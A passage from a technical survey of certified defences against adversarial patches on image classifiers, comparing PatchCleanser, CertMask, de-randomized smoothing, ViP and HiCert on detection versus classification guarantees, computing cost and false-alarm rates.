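A clean image x has *two-mask agreement* if f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks in the covering set. The pairs include those that use the same mask twice, so two-mask agreement implies one-mask agreement. *PatchCleanser* proves that two-mask agreement certifies the correct label for its double-masking procedure, described next.

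1. Label all the one-mask copies of the incoming image. If they agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and set aside the copies with other labels, the disagreers. Apply every mask in the set to a disagreer as a second mask. If all the resulting copies have the disagreer's own label, return it. If not, discard it and test the next one.
3. If no disagreer passes the test, return the most common label.

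Suppose the attacker has changed 111 to 117 so that most one-mask copies get the label 777. The copy without the last digit shows only "11" and gets the label 111, so it disagrees with the majority. Hiding either remaining digit leaves a single 1, which still gets the label 111, so this copy passes and the program returns 111. A copy without the first digit might also disagree, with a label such as 444. When the second mask hides the last digit, only the middle 1 remains and the label becomes 111, so the program discards the copy.

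The proof takes the steps in order. Let x have two-mask agreement, and let x′ contain a patch.

- Step 1 cannot return a wrong label. One of the masks hides the patch, and its copy has the label y, so the copies can only agree on y.
- Step 2 cannot either. Whichever disagreer the program tests, one of the second masks hides the patch. The resulting copy is identical to a copy of the clean image with two masks, and its label is y. Again, the copies can only agree on y.
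- Step 3 would return a wrong label only if the most common label were wrong. In that case, the copy whose mask hides the patch would be a disagreer with the label y. Adding a second mask to it would produce only copies of the clean image, all with the label y, so the program would already have returned y at step 2.

PatchCleanser always returns a label and never rejects an input. Its first round is the detector described earlier, in the form that Li and colleagues use. With the same masks, their detector rejects an image exactly when PatchCleanser starts its second round.

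### The computing cost

With 36 masks, checking one-mask agreement takes 36 passes through the network, plus one if the detector also labels the unmasked image. Checking two-mask agreement takes 666 passes, the same 36 plus one for each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of masks. The images with two masks are also harder to classify, because two masks can hide 16% of the photograph, compared with 8% for one.

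The defender can choose the number of masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, *PatchCleanser*'s formulas give the following.

| Masks in each direction | Mask width | Share of image per mask | Copies for detection | Copies for classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 pixels | 18.4% | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 36 | 666 |
| 12 | 48 pixels | 4.6% | 144 | 10,440 |
| 193 | 32 pixels | 2.0% | 37,249 | about 694 million |

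Smaller masks hide less of the image and so make agreement more likely, but the number of copies needed for classification grows with the square of the number needed for detection. With the same amount of computation, a developer can therefore use much smaller masks for detection. The 666 passes that certify classification with 64-pixel masks would be more than enough to certify detection with 48-pixel masks.

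The MRCert paper (Zhou et al.) reports that PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours to certify the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, or nearly 3 seconds per image. If those runs used 36 masks, checking only whether the one-mask predictions agree would take about 2 hours.

In practice, the difference is usually smaller. On most clean images, the predictions on all the one-mask copies agree and PatchCleanser stops after 36 passes, just as a detector does. But an attacker can force the second round, which raises the total to as many as 666 passes per image. An alternative procedure in the same paper keeps the worst case proportional to the number of masks but has lower clean accuracy. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces computation by applying double-masking to a feature map partway through the network, so that only the later layers have to run for every mask. Double-masking is still the reference method.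 *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several labels, describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label.

### Can one round of masks be enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims to certify the correct label with a single round of masking. The masks are placed so that at least k of them hide each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all the masked copies agree, the program returns their label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that these must be the k copies without the patch. If no label appears exactly k times, it returns the most common one.

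The number of copies then grows in proportion to the number of masks and not with its square, which is the improvement the authors emphasise. But their method needs more masks to begin with. For a 32-pixel patch, a 48-pixel mask and k = 3 × 2, their formula gives

⌈3 × 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ × ⌈2 × 224 / (48 − 32)⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 copies

for every image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 copies for a typical clean image and 666 at worst. With 64-pixel masks, CertMask would need 294.

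The larger problem is that none of the four theorems of Lyu and colleagues proves that the returned label is correct. They concern how many masks it takes to hide every possible patch k times. The rule can return a wrong label. Suppose all 1,176 copies of a clean image have the correct label, and the attacker can choose the label of any copy that still shows part of the patch, as we must assume in a worst-case proof. If the attacker gives exactly six of these copies the same wrong label, that label appears exactly k times and the program returns it.

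Neither another voting rule nor a larger k would fix this. On the display that reads 17, six copies without the first digit would be labeled 77, and six copies without the last digit would be labeled 11. Agreement among one-mask copies certifies only detection, no matter how many masks hide each patch. Lyu and colleagues don't spell out their certification procedure, but if it checks only one-mask copies, their certified accuracies measure detection, and their lead over PatchCleanser comes from comparing two different guarantees.

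### Counting votes over strips

In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed another route to certified classification, called de-randomized smoothing. Each copy of the image shows only a narrow vertical strip. The network labels each strip separately, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. With a 19-pixel-wide strip starting at each of the image's 224 columns, and wrapping around at the edge, there are 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide touches D = 19 + 32 − 1 = 50 of these strips, wherever it is, so it cannot change the other 174 votes.

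The *margin* is the number of votes by which the winner leads the runner-up. The attacker can change at most D votes, and each change can narrow the margin by 2 by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the correct label wins on the clean image by more than 2D votes, it still wins after any attack. Li and colleagues prove this for any collection of voting classifiers. In the example, the clean margin has to exceed 100 votes.

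The copies show strips because this lowers the margin needed to certify the correct label. One could instead hide a square of 200 by 200 pixels at each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, again with wrapping, which would leave a cross of two bands visible, each 24 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch would touch the cross in 21,615 of the copies, so the correct label would need a margin of more than 43,230 votes out of 50,176, or 86%, compared with 45% for the strips.

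Their own detection certificate uses unanimity rather than margins. A detection rule for votes follows from the same count, although it is not from their paper. The rule accepts the winning label only if its margin is above D, and otherwise rejects the image. Under this rule, every clean image whose correct label has a margin above D meets the joint criterion.

- The detector accepts the clean image, because the margin is above D.
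- Suppose it also accepted an altered version with a wrong label z. Then z would lead the correct label by more than D votes on the altered image, while trailing it by more than D on the clean one. The difference between the two would have shifted by more than 2D votes, and the attacker can shift it by at most 2D.

Suppose 140 strips of a clean sign vote for "stop", 70 for "speed limit" and 14 for other labels. The margin is 70, which is too small for a classification certificate. If an attacker turns 50 "stop" votes into "speed limit" votes, "speed limit" leads 120 to 90, and a plain vote count returns the wrong label. The detector rejects the image because it requires a lead above 50 and this lead is only 30.

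The detector can use a threshold t other than D. If it accepts margins above t, a clean margin of 2D − t is enough to prevent it from accepting a wrong label. Choosing t involves the same trade-off as choosing the radius r that a distance-based detector checks. The joint criterion needs the smallest clean margin when t = D.

Detection thus halves the required margin, just as it halves the required radius in Tramèr's result for distances. Unlike detection with masks, detection with a margin saves no computation, since both guarantees need the same 224 votes. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues name only one certified patch detector that isn't based on masks, their own CrossCert, which cross-checks different certified classifiers and doesn't use a margin.

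### Counting patches instead of pixels

Tramèr's proofs don't cover patches, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance. If an attacker puts a 32-pixel patch in one corner of an image 224 pixels wide, and then another in the opposite corner, each step changes a square 32 pixels wide, but the smallest square that contains both changes is the whole image. With a true distance, two steps of 32 could never take you further than 64.

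The number of patches behaves like a distance if the distance between two images is the smallest number of 32 by 32 squares that together contain every pixel in which they differ. Going from one image to another by way of a third can't take fewer patches than going directly. An attack with one patch has distance 1, and distances are always whole numbers, like the number of flipped bits in a code. Both of Tramèr's constructions work for an attack with two patches, because the image with only one of the patches is the midpoint between the original and the attacked image. A detector that handles two patches should therefore correspond to a classifier that handles one.

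An image has t-mask agreement if every copy of it with t masks gets the true label. Two such images with different labels must be at least t + 1 patches apart. If t patches contained all their differences, t masks could hide them, and the masked copies would be identical but need different labels. In the mask proofs, images with t-mask agreement are therefore like codewords, and the minimum distance between those with different labels determines how many patches a defender can detect or correct.

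| Masks applied at once | Copies with 36 masks | Minimum distance in patches | Patches detected | Patches corrected | Bus routes with this property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 and 77 |
| 2 | 666 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 111 and 777 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1111 and 7777 |
| 4 | 66,711 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11111 and 77777 |

Detecting two patches and correcting one both depend on two-mask agreement. This table is inferred from the proofs above and can be checked against two published defences.

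The MRCert paper agrees with it, noting that a defender against two patches must apply two masks at once to detect them and four to recover the label. MRCert's method also matches the row for three masks. In a code with minimum distance 4, the receiver can correct one error and at the same time detect two. If a clean image has three-mask agreement, MRCert's procedure returns the correct label after an attacker adds one patch. If the attacker adds two, the procedure either returns the correct label or fails, and a failure shows that there is more than one patch.

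For two patches, Li and colleagues' ViP detector uses a single mask that can hide both patches wherever they are, rather than a pair of masks. It treats the image as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom, so on a grid of 14 by 14 tiles, two patches are never more than 7 tiles apart in either direction. Each patch touches at most 3 tiles in each direction, so a window of 10 by 10 tiles can always hide both. This takes only 196 masked copies of the image, but each copy hides 51% of it. Pairs of 3 by 3 blocks would hide at most 9% but would take 10,440 copies.

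So two-mask agreement is not the only way to certify the detection of two patches. ViP's certificate also guarantees that images with different labels are at least three patches apart, so in principle a defender could use it to correct one patch. Tramèr's construction would do this by searching every image within one patch of the received one, which no computer could finish. PatchCleanser's second round replaces the search with at most 630 extra masked copies, but it requires the network to stay correct under any two masks, which ViP's certificate does not establish.

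Detecting one patch has no counterpart in correct classification, because no attack uses half a patch. Even a proof that a defence detects every 32-pixel patch does not guarantee correct classification against a one-pixel patch. For example, two clean images with different labels could differ only in two distant pixels. Both can have one-mask agreement, because no single mask hides both pixels. An image with only one of the two changes is then one pixel away from each original, so any label it receives is wrong for at least one of them. Real networks are unlikely to change their label because of two pixels in this way, but the certificate alone does not exclude it.

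## How large is the measured gap for patches?

Nearly every recent paper on certified patch defences reports results for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The share of photographs certified depends on both the underlying network and the guarantee, so the table below shows both.

Most rows use ViT-B, the base-size vision transformer. "MAE" marks networks first trained as masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing tiles of an image. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues) uses ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Its detector keeps only the strongest responses in an early layer and masks only the image regions that feed them, which reduces the number of masked copies to fewer than 100 per image. MSGreedyCutout is a rival defence whose result Lyu and colleagues quote.

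| Defence | Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCert | ResNet-50 | 58.5% (rejections as errors) | 55.4% | |
| PatchCensor, as pretrained | ViT-B | 81.8% | 67.2% | |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | ViT-B | 82.7% | 69.4% | |
| ViP detector | ViT-B, MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | |
| One-mask agreement, run for the PatchCURE paper | ViT-B, MAE | 74.3% (rejections as errors) | 74.3% | |
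| De-randomized smoothing | ResNet | 44.4% | | 14.0% |
| ViP classifier | ViT-B, MAE | 70.4% | | 40.3% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B, MAE | 82.5% | | 61.1% |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | ViT-B, MAE | 82.5% | | 61.6% |
| PatchCleanser, extra training data | ViT-B | 83.9% | | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | vision transformer | 82.4% | | 64.9% |
| CertMask | ViT-B | 84.5% | | 75.5% (claimed) |

The measured gap varies widely depending on which rows are compared. The ViP detector is 60 points ahead of de-randomized smoothing and 10 points ahead of MSGreedyCutout, while ScaleCert's detector trails PatchCleanser's classifier by 6 points. Detection is the easier guarantee on any one network, so ScaleCert's deficit reflects a difference between the networks rather than the guarantees.

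### What else changes from row to row

The result depends heavily on how the network was trained. PatchCensor and the ViP detector use the same proof and the same 144 masked copies of each photograph. Li and colleagues ran this method on three versions of ViT-B. The original version reached 67.2%, a version trained with stronger data augmentation (DeiT) 71.4%, and the masked autoencoder 74.6%. The first two have almost the same clean accuracy, 81.8% and 81.9%, so the 4-point gap between them comes from how well each network classifies images with missing tiles.

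*PatchCURE* notes that PatchCleanser's original figures are slightly higher because its network was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. This accounts for about one point in the table.

The papers also treat rejected clean images differently. ScaleCert's ResNet-50 labels about 74% of clean images correctly, but the detector's rejections lower this to 58.5%. Huang and colleagues ignore rejections when computing PatchCensor's clean accuracy, as do Li and colleagues for ViP. If a detector accepts only unanimous answers, counting rejections as errors makes its clean accuracy equal to its certified accuracy. *PatchCURE* therefore lists ViP at 74.6% for both, while Li and colleagues report 83.7% clean accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy.

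For ImageNet, the abstract of the PatchCensor paper gives 67.1%, the result without fine-tuning, while the main table gives 69.4%, the result after fine-tuning on images with missing tiles. The main table pairs the 69.4% with a clean accuracy of 81.8%, which belongs to the network before fine-tuning. For traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) and a 2% patch, one table gives 83.7% certified detection and another 70.3%, both after fine-tuning. For small CIFAR-10 images and a 2.4% patch, the paper gives 84.1% in one place and 88.9% in another. These discrepancies are as large as some of the gaps between the two guarantees.

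Reported results for older defences can also vary between papers. For PatchGuard++ on ImageNet with a 2% patch, Han and colleagues report 33.9% certified detection, Huang and colleagues quote four settings between 28.0% and 39.0%, and *PatchCURE* reports 49.8%. Part of this range comes from the defence's adjustable threshold.

The choice of masks also affects certified accuracy. A faster setting of PatchCleanser, presumably with fewer and larger masks, processes 12.5 images a second instead of 2.1, but its certified accuracy drops from 61.1% to 55.1%.

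### Both guarantees on one network

Against a 32-pixel patch, Li and colleagues certified detection on 74.6% of photographs and correct classification on 40.3%, a gap of 34 percentage points. Both results started from the same pretrained network, the ViT-B masked autoencoder.

Most of that gap comes from the classification method. The detector shows the network 95% of the photograph at a time, while the classifier votes over strips that each show about 8% of it. Even with no patch present, the classifier labels only 70.4% of photographs correctly, compared with 83.7% for the full network. Longer fine-tuning raised the certified figure from 40.3% to 41.4%, and a larger network reached 45.4%.

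Double-masking, PatchCleanser's method, hides much less of the image than voting over strips does. *PatchCURE* reports 61.1% for double-masking on a ViT-B masked autoencoder and 74.3% for a detector that requires one-mask agreement on the same type of network, which reduces the gap to 13 points. The other 21 points in ViP's gap come from voting over strips.

The detector in this comparison probably used smaller masks than the classifier, PatchCleanser. The detector handles 2.5 images a second and the undefended network handles 191.7, so the detector has time for about 77 network passes per image. One-mask agreement with 64-pixel masks needs only 36 passes. PatchCleanser handles 2.1 images a second, so the 13-point gap compares the two methods at roughly equal running time. The gap might be smaller at equal mask size, because smaller masks help the detector.

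*PatchCURE* also includes three networks that avoid this problem by masking a feature map, as PatchGuard++ does, in which each feature depends on only a limited region of the image. The same design gives a detector when used with one-mask agreement and a classifier when used with double-masking, and both run almost as fast as an undefended network.

The last column of the table, calculated from the region sizes, gives the smallest share of the feature map that a mask must hide to be sure of removing every feature that a 32-pixel patch can affect.

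| Region behind each feature | Clean accuracy as a classifier | Certified detection | Certified classification | Gap | Smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 32 pixels | 78.3% | 64.7% | 44.2% | 20.5 points | 28.6% |
| 224 × 16 pixels | 76.3% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 16.4 points | 21.4% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 71.3% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 12.7 points | 8.2% |

Applying a second mask hurts performance more when each mask hides more of the image. With the widest regions, two masks can hide 57% of the feature map. With the smallest regions, they hide at most 16%, and the gap is close to the 13 points between PatchCleanser and the one-mask detector. These three networks put the gap at 13 to 21 points for a 2% patch. This is the fairest estimate in the literature covered here because the two guarantees differ only in the final step.

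### CertMask's results as a second measurement

CertMask's 75.5% certified classification would put classification ahead of every detector in the table. But as the previous section explained, a single round of masks can certify only detection.

The paper's experiments support reading the figure as a measure of detection. Lyu and colleagues vary k, the number of masks that hide each possible patch, for a patch covering 3% of the photograph. They report 78.6% certified accuracy for k = 1, a plausible share for one-mask agreement, and 74.0% for k = 6. A drop is expected if the certificate requires all copies to agree, since a higher k means more copies.

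On this reading, CertMask's 13.4-point lead over PatchCleanser measures the gap between detection and classification, and is close to the 13.2 points from *PatchCURE*. The comparison then shows how the gap changes with the network, the patch size and the dataset.

| Dataset and network | Patch size | One round of masks (CertMask) | Two rounds (PatchCleanser) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 1% | 77.6% | 66.4% | 11.2 points |
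| ImageNet, ViT | 2% | 75.5% | 62.1% | 13.4 points |
| ImageNet, ViT | 3% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 15.0 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 2% | 69.8% | 53.0% | 16.8 points |
| ImageNet, ResMLP | 2% | 69.8% | 53.8% | 16.0 points |
| ImageNette, ViT | 2% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.4% | 97.7% | 94.3% | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 2.4% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 7.3 points |

The gap grows with the patch and is smaller for the vision transformer than for the other two networks. It almost disappears on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, where the network rarely needs the part of the picture that a second mask hides. (The comparison is not exact, because CertMask used 48-pixel masks for the 2% patch and many more copies of each image than PatchCleanser needs.)

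### Larger patches

Detection can still be certified for patches much larger than 2% of the image. Huang et al. and Li et al. tested detectors against patches covering up to a quarter of the image.

| Patch width | Share of the image | PatchCensor, as pretrained | PatchCensor, fine-tuned | ViP, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 67.2% | 69.4% | 74.6% |
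| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 56.4% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 62.9% |
| 96 pixels | 18.4% | 44.1% | 50.7% | 58.4% |
| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 53.4% |

The gap can also be measured by patch size. On a ViT-B masked autoencoder, PatchCleanser certifies the correct label for 61.1% of photographs against a 32-pixel patch. The ViP detector certifies 62.9% against an 80-pixel patch. For about the same share of photographs, certifying detection instead of the correct label therefore allows a patch two and a half times as wide, with more than six times the area. No theorem predicts this ratio, because Tramèr's factor of two does not cover patch widths.

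For a 32-pixel patch, ViP's faster detector, which leaves out full-height bands of tiles and needs only 12 copies, certified 70.6% of photographs. That is 4 points lower than the detector with 144 copies and 9 points higher than PatchCleanser. For a 16-pixel patch, it took 0.11 seconds per image instead of 0.92.

The gap between ViP's own detector and classifier is 30 points for a 24-pixel patch, 34 points for 32 pixels and 35 points for 40 pixels. The increase from 30 to 34 points is partly an effect of the tiles. A 24-pixel patch and a 32-pixel patch can both touch 3 by 3 tiles, so the detector masks the same area and certifies the same 74.6% for both, while the classifier drops from 45.0% to 40.3%.

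Classification certificates become scarce for very large patches. Lyu and colleagues show that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to nearly zero at a patch width of 130 pixels, about a third of the image. Two masks large enough to hide such a patch could together remove two thirds of the photograph. Huang and colleagues left classification out of their large-patch experiments, reporting that the networks were hard to train in that setting.

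### Other kinds of images

Huang and colleagues also compared the guarantees on traffic signs and on Food-101, a 101-class set of food photographs. On Food-101 with a 2% patch, PatchCensor certified detection on 67.6% of images. PatchGuard, an older classification defence which masks features that each depend on a small region of the image, certified correct classification on 46.6%, and de-randomized smoothing did so on 17.3%. On traffic signs, PatchGuard certified 33.6% and de-randomized smoothing 16.0%. The paper's tables give conflicting detection figures for traffic signs, 70.3% and 83.7%.

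Without fine-tuning, PatchCensor certifies only 40.9% of traffic signs against a 2% patch, compared with 67.2% of ImageNet photographs, although the network labels 97.4% of the signs correctly when there is no attack. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the sign fills most of the picture, so a mask is more likely to hide an important part of it. Fine-tuning raised the certified share by 29 points on traffic signs, but only 2 points on ImageNet.

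*PatchCURE* found a similar result for classification. One of its middle-speed networks correctly labels 95.7% of house-number images (SVHN) but certifies only 33.8% of them. The same design certifies 70.3% of images in CIFAR-10, 40.2% in CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, and 47.5% in ImageNet. Digits may be like the bus displays 11 and 77 in the previous section, where a detector could be certified but no classifier could.

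The measured gap is wider for small objects. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images inside a fixed-size frame and retrained the classification defences at each size, always with a 5-by-5-pixel patch.

| Width of the picture inside the 32-pixel frame | PatchCensor (detection) | PatchGuard (classification) | De-randomized smoothing (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 88.9% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
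| 28 pixels | 84.5% | 44.7% | 42.2% |
| 24 pixels | 77.9% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| 20 pixels | 66.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

De-randomized smoothing needs a lead of more than 16 votes out of 32 to certify an image here. When the object is small, many strips miss it and the classifier can only guess from them, so few images reach that lead. Among the 20% of ImageNet photographs with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, PatchGuard 18.7% and de-randomized smoothing 11.0%.

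Huang and colleagues take these results as a reason to prefer detection, but both classification methods rely on evidence from small regions, so the experiment mainly shows the weakness of that design. The experiment did not include PatchCleanser, which, like a detector, hides a small part of the image and leaves the rest visible. A small object would also make PatchCleanser's double-masking harder, since two masks can cover more of the object than one, but there is no reason to expect a drop to 1%.

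### Two patches for a detector, one for a classifier

Detecting two patches requires the same separation between clean images as correcting one, as explained in the previous section. If real networks follow the theory closely, certified detection of two patches should be about as common as certified correct classification under one patch.

On the ViT-B masked autoencoder, Li and colleagues' detector certified 33.3% of photographs against two 32-pixel patches, and their classifier certified 40.3% against one, a gap of 7 points. The gap depends partly on the model and patch size. With DeiT, the detector certified 26.4% against two patches, while a classifier based on the same strip voting certified 38.3% against one. With 40-pixel patches, the masked autoencoder's figures were 23.9% and 35.6%. Both of these gaps are about 12 points.

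Both of ViP's methods are weak for their respective guarantees. Its two-patch detector hides about half of the photograph in every copy and, unlike the classifier, was not fine-tuned for such large hidden areas. ViP's 33.3% for two patches is far below PatchCleanser's 61.1% for one.

PatchCleanser's certificates imply a better two-patch detector. The 61.1% is the share of photographs with two-mask agreement, which also certifies detection of two patches. A detector that accepts a photograph only if all copies with two masks get the same label would therefore be certified against two 32-pixel patches on the same 61.1%, almost twice ViP's figure. It would have to try every pair of masks on every photograph, whereas PatchCleanser usually stops after the first round.

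With this detector, the share of inputs certified for two-patch detection equals the share certified for one-patch classification by construction. The 13-point gap between the two guarantees for one patch is therefore also the drop in certified detection from one patch to two.

### Certificates for single pixels

In image segmentation, each pixel can have its own certificate. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura and colleagues (2022) proposed Demasked Smoothing, which can certify either detection or correct classification. It masks part of the image, fills in the hidden part with an existing inpainting network, and runs an ordinary segmentation network on the completed picture. Neither network needs special training.

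For detection, a pixel is certified if it has one-mask agreement across the completed pictures. For certified classification, each copy hides much more of the image so that a patch can influence only a minority of the copies, and the majority decides the pixel's label. The inpainting network therefore has to fill in far more of the scene for classification.

On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, the method certified detection for an average of 64% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image. It certified a correct label for 48% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5%. The 16-point gap would be wider at equal patch sizes, because detection was tested against the larger patch.

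## What do alarms cost, and who can set them off?

A detector that requires one-mask agreement rejects every correctly labelled clean photograph that it cannot certify. Zhou and colleagues, who developed HiCert, measured how often this happens with a ViT-B masked autoencoder that labels 82.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Against a 32-pixel patch, with 36 masks, the detector certified 69.3% of the photographs. It rejected the other correctly labelled photographs, 13.2% of the total, so its false alert ratio was 13.2/82.5, or 16.0%.

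Developers can raise or lower that figure by using the network's confidence, a score between 0 and 1 that comes with each label. PatchGuard++ and HiCert both compare the network's confidence on every masked copy with a threshold τ. PatchGuard++ does this to raise fewer alarms, and HiCert does it to certify more images.

### Two ways to treat a doubtful copy

In PatchGuard++, a masked copy can set off an alarm only if its label differs from the input's label and its confidence is above τ. Xiang and Mittal treat copies with lower confidence as abstaining. Certification therefore requires more than one-mask agreement. Every masked copy of the clean image must get the true label with confidence above τ. The copy that hides the patch then keeps its label and confidence during an attack, so it sets off the alarm if the input gets a wrong label.

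HiCert treats low confidence as suspicious, even in a copy whose label agrees with the input's.

| Rule | Accepts an input if | Certifies a clean image if |
|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | every copy gets the input's own label | every copy gets the true label |
| PatchGuard++ | no copy gets a different label with confidence above τ | every copy gets the true label with confidence above τ |
| HiCert | every copy gets the input's own label with confidence of at least τ | every copy with a wrong label has confidence below τ |

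Take a clean photograph of a dog that the network labels correctly, with 36 masked copies and τ = 0.8.

| Masked copies | One-mask agreement | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 "dog", all above 0.8 | accepts, certified | accepts, certified | accepts, certified |
| 36 "dog", one of them at 0.7 | accepts, certified | accepts, not certified | rejects, certified |
| 35 "dog", one "cat" at 0.6 | rejects, not certified | accepts, not certified | rejects, certified |
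| 35 "dog", one "cat" at 0.95 | rejects, not certified | rejects, not certified | rejects, not certified |

PatchGuard++ and HiCert agree in the top and bottom rows. In the two middle rows, PatchGuard++ accepts the photograph without a certificate, while HiCert rejects it with a certificate.

By HiCert's theorem, if every wrongly labelled copy of a clean image has confidence below τ, the detector warns on every altered version that gets a wrong label. To prove this, suppose the attacker adds a patch that makes the network give a wrong label, for example "cat" for the dog. Here too, the copy that hides the patch has the same label and confidence as the matching copy of the clean photograph.

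- If that copy has the label "dog", it disagrees with "cat" and the detector warns.
- If it has some other wrong label, such as "fox", it also disagrees and the detector warns.
- If it has the label "cat", it agrees with the altered image. But it was a wrongly labelled copy of the clean photograph, so its confidence is below τ, and the detector warns for that reason.

The last case defeats one-mask agreement because the attacker can make every label "cat". However, the attacker cannot raise the model's confidence on the copy where the mask covers the patch. Neither the theorem nor the certificate requires the detector to accept the clean photograph.

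HiCert's use of confidence requires no extra passes through the network, because the network already returns a confidence with every label. Zhou and colleagues report that HiCert takes 0.155 seconds per photograph with 36 masks, compared with 0.004 seconds for the network alone. Using only 4 larger masks cuts the time to 0.02 seconds and barely changes the share of images with a certificate, but it raises the false alert ratio by about 5 points.

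### When the mask hides the object

At τ = 0.9, HiCert still fails to certify a few photographs that the network labels correctly. Zhou and colleagues inspected these by hand and found two kinds.

One photograph shows a combination lock. When a mask covers the dial, the network labels the picture "padlock" with confidence 0.95. Another photograph, labelled "flagpole", shows a church beside the flag. When a mask covers the flag, the network labels the picture "church" with confidence 0.96. Both labels are reasonable, because the masked pictures do show a padlock and a church.

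Some such images cannot have a useful detection certificate. If the dial is small enough for a patch to cover, the attacker can paint plain metal over it and produce a believable photograph of a padlock. A detector that accepts real padlocks has no basis for rejecting this one. For other images, the problem is that the masks are larger than the patch and so also remove genuine parts of the picture. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future methods use this genuine content.

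### What HiCert's certificates cost

The table gives ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch, with the same network and masks in every row. The first column of results counts rejected clean images as certified if they have a certificate, as Zhou and colleagues do, and the second applies the joint criterion.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Joint criterion | False alert ratio | All clean images rejected | Clean images accepted with a wrong label |
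|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 24.1% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 3.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 1.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 86.1% | 0.2% |
| HiCert, τ = 1 | 82.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

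By the first count, HiCert at 0.8 certifies nearly every photograph that the network labels correctly. By the joint criterion, it does much worse than the one-mask detector, and worse still as τ rises. It cannot do better than the one-mask detector on this criterion with any network or threshold. To meet the criterion, HiCert must accept the clean image with its true label, which it does only if every masked copy gets that label. Any such image already has one-mask agreement, so it also counts toward the one-mask detector's 69.3%.

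Moving from one-mask agreement to HiCert at 0.8 adds certificates for 12.7% of all photographs, which the network labels correctly but both detectors reject when clean. However, HiCert rejects another 26.9% that the one-mask detector accepts and certifies, or about two newly rejected photographs for each of these new certificates. It also certifies 11.9% of photographs that the network mislabels.

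A certificate on a rejected image has some value, because it rules out a patch that turns off the warning and leaves a wrong label.

By contrast, PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8 almost never raises a false alarm, but it certifies only 42.4% of photographs and accepts nearly all of the network's mistakes. Xiang and Mittal found a similar trade-off on their original, weaker network. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and lowered clean accuracy, counting rejections as errors, only from 62.9% to 60.9%. At τ = 0.3, certified accuracy was 45.4% and clean accuracy was 56.1%.

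PatchGuard++ and HiCert have identical joint figures at the same τ, because both accept and certify a correctly labelled image exactly when all its copies have the true label with confidence above τ. PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy therefore gives HiCert's joint figure and false alert ratio on the other datasets Zhou and colleagues tested. The table uses τ = 0.8 and patches of 2% to 2.4% of the image.

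| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One-mask certified accuracy | HiCert certified accuracy | HiCert, joint criterion | False alerts, one-mask | False alerts, HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.5% | 69.3% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 16.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 52.0% | 16.9% | 42.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.5% | 74.3% | 91.7% | 54.1% | 23.8% | 44.5% |

Stronger attackers also raise HiCert's false alert rate more than they reduce the share of photographs it certifies. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with τ = 0.8, the attacker could change 1% of the pixels. When those pixels formed one square patch, HiCert certified 82.0% of the photographs and rejected 47.1% of the correctly labelled clean ones. When they were split between two squares, it certified 80.2% and rejected 61.2%.

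Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that HiCert simply warns more often. They answer that safety usually comes before usefulness in critical systems, citing frequent false alarms in earthquake detection and maintenance that interrupts nuclear power plants. They also point out that at τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the clean photographs HiCert accepts are labeled correctly, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement.

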